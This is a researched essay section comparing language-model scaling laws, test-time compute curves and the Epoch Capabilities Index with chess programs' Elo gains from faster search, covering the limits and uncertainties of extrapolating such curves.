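A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. Its *loss* on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this loss over text the model did not see in training. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a loss of 3.0.

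### Loss and training compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power of the number of parameters (exponent 0.076), of the number of tokens (0.095) and of the training compute C (0.050), provided nothing else held the model back. For compute,

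loss = (constant / C)^0.050

Doubling the compute multiplies a language model's loss by 0.966, and increasing it tenfold multiplies the loss by 0.89. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude, or about 27 doublings, compared with eleven doublings in the Houdini 3 chess experiment.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues added a floor. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call the resulting formula arguably the most popular one for fitting such laws:

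loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become, because text is not perfectly predictable.

The two teams disagreed about how to spend a larger budget. By Kaplan's rule, ten times the compute should buy a model 5.4 times as large and less than twice as much data. The rule usually drawn from Hoffmann's work is about 20 tokens per parameter at every size, so both should grow 3.2 times. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the teams counted differently, since Kaplan's left out the parameters that store the vocabulary. (Chinchilla is the name of Hoffmann's model.)

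One of Hoffmann's three estimates also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the estimate was wrong partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The estimate's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected estimate agreed with the other two, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on dividing the computing budget still holds.

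Extrapolating the loss itself is riskier. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard method's curve. At 300 times the largest training run, these curves' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, or about four to seven doublings. A chess forecaster who didn't know whether a doubling was worth 50 or 100 points faced a similar uncertainty, because closing a 600-point gap would take 12 doublings at the lower rate and six at the higher.

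### Axes, slopes and ceilings

The table compares the chess curve with the loss law and with a third kind of curve, which plots a trained model's accuracy against the computation it uses to answer.

| | Chess curve | Loss law | Test-time curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis, logarithmic | Search speed or time per move | Training compute, parameters or data | Tokens, samples or operations per answer |
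| Vertical axis | Elo rating | Loss on unseen text, logarithmic | Share of problems solved |
| What stays fixed | The program | The training method | The trained model |
| Ceiling | Perfect play, at an unknown distance | E, estimated from the fit | 100 per cent, or less if the answer key has errors |

Loss has a clear advantage over Elo because researchers can measure it for a single model on a fixed text, so it doesn't depend on a pool of opponents or on how often they draw. It does depend on the text and on how the words are split into tokens, which is why Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to the constants in their formulas. Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do, whereas a rating difference directly predicts a match score.

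The exponents of the two kinds of curve can't be compared. Belle's 100 points per doubling correspond to an exponent of 0.83 for the odds of winning a game, while Kaplan's compute law has an exponent of 0.050 for the average loss per token. Whether returns diminish also depends on how they are measured. Starting from a loss of 3.0, Kaplan's first doubling of compute removes 0.10 and the tenth removes 0.07. Yet each doubling removes 3.4 per cent of the remaining loss, so the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

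In both fields, it is hard to estimate the limit of performance from data far from that limit. Different curves fitted to Komodo's results gave very different limits. In the loss law, E, the floor, has to be fitted together with four other numbers, and a higher floor with a steeper slope can look much like a lower floor with a gentler one. Hex was the exception, because Jones had a perfect player to measure against.

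A straight section of a scaling curve may not continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a loss law as a local empirical model, since its slope can differ between experimental regimes. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) propose a formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends, and they list Elo among the measures it can describe. With enough bends the formula could fit any smooth curve, so they tested it on points held back from the fit. It gave the best extrapolations for 69 per cent of their image tasks and 75 per cent of their language tasks, while a single power law with a floor was best for about 5 per cent of each.

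In chess, the Elo gained per doubling of search speed depends on the algorithm. Alpha-beta pruning roughly doubles that gain, and the gain was smaller in Stockfish 15 than in Stockfish 7.

For language models, it is an open question whether better methods change the slope of the line relating capability to computing power or only shift it. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape hardly affected its loss: a network with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of one with 48 narrow layers. But they were comparing versions of one design. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year, though estimates from different model families range from no saving to fiftyfold. They assume that better methods shift the line without changing its slope, but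 did not have enough data to test this.

### The closer counterpart is thinking time

Scaling laws for language model loss compare different models, each trained with more compute than the last. Doubling a chess program's search speed leaves the program and its evaluation function unchanged, so it is more like letting a trained model work longer on its answer.

The modern version of that experiment begins with OpenAI's o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good results) to write out its reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted its accuracy on AIME, a 15-problem mathematics exam for strong American school students, against the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and for thinking before answering in another. In both, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. The horizontal axes had no numbers, so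 outsiders couldn't calculate the slopes. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that the training axis probably didn't show total training compute, because that would mean OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 on top of barely trained language models.

OpenAI did publish figures for repeated attempts at the 2024 exams.

| Samples per problem | How the answer was chosen | Problems solved, of 15 | Gain per doubling, percentage points |
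|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only one sample | 11.1 (74%) | – |
| 64 | Consensus of the samples | 12.5 (83%) | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | Ranking by a learned scoring function | 13.9 (93%) | 2.4 |

The gain per doubling seems to rise, but the method of choosing the answer changed along the way, so a curve drawn through both methods mixes the effect of better selection with that of more computation. Tech 3 posed the same problem for chess.

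Results from a programming contest, the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, show more clearly how much selection matters. A version of o1 trained further for programming generated many candidate programs for each problem and could submit 50. It scored 213 points with a strategy for picking submissions, and would have averaged 156 if they had been picked at random. With 10,000 submissions and no strategy, it scored 362. Going from 50 random submissions to 10,000 is 7.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 27 points on average. The extra submissions help only because the contest's judges test every program and count the good ones.

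A straight line on a chart of accuracy against the logarithm of computing power doesn't show that a model uses extra computing power efficiently. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares o1's chart with results from running a model hundreds or thousands of times and keeping any correct answer. Those curves also look straight while accuracy climbs from about 20 to about 80 per cent, because that range is the middle of an S-shaped curve, and o1's line could be the same. Forethought guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but finds little evidence for it in the published chart.

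If an exam is treated as an opponent in the rating formula, the middle of its scoring range, from 20 to 80 per cent, spans only 482 Elo points. The Houdini 3 experiment covered about four times that range, and the decline in its gains was visible only because the range was so wide. A straight line across the middle of one exam is therefore much weaker evidence of steady gains than a straight line across the Houdini 3 range would be.

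Thinking also takes a lot of time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reports that o1 took 70 hours on 400 visual puzzles that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, finished in 30 minutes. That is 140 times as long, or about seven doublings.

As in Hex, a developer can trade test-time compute against training compute. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter counts only training compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also counts the compute used to draw repeated samples, and concludes that it is then more efficient to train on more data than the rule recommends.

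### Where the test-time curves flatten

By 2025, researchers outside the large companies could measure these curves on models whose weights anyone can download. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, ran 19 models on five sets of mathematics and science problems and estimated the arithmetic operations behind each answer. The best accuracy for a given amount of compute rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, then levelled off. It levelled off below 10¹⁶ operations per question on school arithmetic and a set of standard competition problems, but at much higher compute on the 2025 AIME and a set of graduate science questions.

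Those curves share a weakness with Newborn's plot of chess programs. Most of the points are different models, so both the model and the amount of computation change along the curve. Only a few models had an adjustable setting for how long to reason. The levelling-off may therefore partly reflect which models were available in 2025.

*INTEGRALBENCH* (2025), a test of definite integrals, tracked each language model separately. Every model gained quickly at first and then reached a plateau, but the saturation point differed between models, as it does between chess engines. Kimi-K1.5 had reached its best accuracy after about 20 per cent of its tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 was still improving slightly after 80 per cent.

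Extra reasoning can even make a language model less accurate. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested this by preventing models from ending their reasoning and inserting "Wait" until they had produced a minimum number of tokens. Accuracy fell past some point, and using the tokens for several separate lines of reasoning consistently worked better. Doubling a chess program's time did not reduce its strength in any of the matches. A chess program uses extra time to start another round of search, as it was designed to do, while a model forced past its own stopping point may have nothing useful left to try and may abandon a correct answer.

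Prucs and colleagues found that 97 per cent of their models spent more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. Hard problems lead to both longer answers and more wrong ones, so plotting accuracy against the length of individual answers would make longer reasoning look harmful even if it helped. To measure its effect, the experimenter has to fix the compute budget in advance, as time controls fix thinking time in a chess match.

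*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared ways of using test-time compute, based on more than 30 billion tokens generated with eight models. No strategy was best everywhere, but for each type of model, performance with the best available strategy kept improving as compute increased. This is consistent with the harm from forcing a model to think longer, because a user can switch from one long attempt to several parallel ones, which changes the algorithm as well as the amount of compute.

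Evidence from 2026 still shows diminishing gains, including for the agents that Liu and colleagues compared with independent attempts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that gains from test-time compute are not guaranteed and depend on the task and on how the system searches for or checks answers.

### Capability scales that resemble Elo

A single exam runs out of room at 100 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, joins many benchmarks into one long scale, much as a rating list joins players who never meet. Ho and colleagues describe the method. A model with capability C is expected to score, on a benchmark with difficulty D,

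score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the Elo formula with the benchmark as the opponent, except that each benchmark has its own slope, α, while Elo uses the same slope for every pair of players. The model scores 50 per cent when C equals D.

The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its predictions stay the same if the same amount is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is multiplied by a positive constant and every α is divided by it. Elo fixed the unit of his scale by convention, while Epoch AI fixes both the unit and the starting point by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Elo ratings, only differences are meaningful, and the scale has no maximum.

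Within families of models made by the same method, capability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though each family had only four models. The slopes for three generations of Meta's LLaMA models work out to between 0.08 and 0.14 of the paper's original units per doubling. The conversion from ECI to Elo depends on the benchmark's slope. A doubling corresponds to 14 to 24 Elo points on WinoGrande, whose slope the team set to 1, and would correspond to 72 to 120 on a benchmark five times as steep.

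The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so nothing forces capability to rise in a straight line with either. But within the range of one benchmark, some of the straightness comes from the choice of formula. Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped formula partly because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve when plotted against time and compute, and such a formula turns that curve into a straight line. They also tried a formula in which the score rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 per cent and then stops. It fitted the scores about equally well, but under it, the slow start and finish of the same S-curve would count as slow growth in capability.

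The formula can't by itself make the line continue at the same pace from an easy benchmark to a hard one. The team did find a change of pace, with the best models improving by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. This is a reason to trust the scale a little more, though the same procedure also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that had none.

Draws compress chess ratings near the top, while ECI stays sensitive because Epoch keeps adding harder benchmarks. Otherwise, it would flatten as models approached perfect scores, even if they kept improving. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which benchmarks are available. When the team repeatedly dropped some at random, estimated growth mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, so the choice of benchmarks affects the slope more than whether a trend appears at all.

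A plot of ECI against training compute can also attribute to training gains that came from thinking time. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the index takes each model's best score across its settings, including different levels of thinking effort. All the models that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and the end of the study were reasoning models. Some of their gain over earlier models came from computation that the training axis leaves out, just as Deep Blue's rating reflected work on its chess knowledge as well as its search speed.

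Equal gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) need not be equal gains in anything people care about. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A steady climb in ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

### Chess as a precedent

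Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge, and uses chess as one of its main examples. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso (2022) compared chess and Go with weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that steady improvement in these fields took exponentially growing computing power. On this view, the chess curve is an early example of a common pattern. It is also unusually well measured, because anyone could repeat the experiment with one program and a clock.

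One objection is that chess made this easy because a program knows the rules exactly and can work out the position after any sequence of moves without error. Belle could examine 160,000 positions a second. A model that plans a business or writes a history has no such simulator. Forethought adds that trying many answers is practical only where somebody can easily check which one is right. Consistent with this, people in OpenAI's tests strongly preferred the answers of o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o's in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some tasks that depended on natural language. Prucs and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended problems, and Jones acknowledged that the smoothness of the Hex curves might be specific to a game with such simple rules.

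Regular returns to computation don't require a bounded game with exact rules. Predicting text is nothing like such a game, yet language models' loss fell predictably over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Like a language model, a chess program can't check that its choices are right. It can calculate the positions its moves lead to, but it usually has to estimate who is winning in them. The Belle and Hitech programs still gained about 200 Elo points for each extra ply of search, with quite crude estimates.

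The objection is stronger for thinking time, where the analogy with chess is otherwise closest. The test-time curves above come almost entirely from problems whose answers a computer can mark. A partial exception is a 2024 METR experiment, reproduced by Forethought, which gave human experts and language models various amounts of time for machine-learning research tasks. The humans' scores rose more steeply with time than any tested model's, but those models are now old, and the tasks still had a numerical score. To measure the gain from a doubling on work that takes weeks to judge, researchers would first need enough reliable verdicts, whereas every chess game ends with one.
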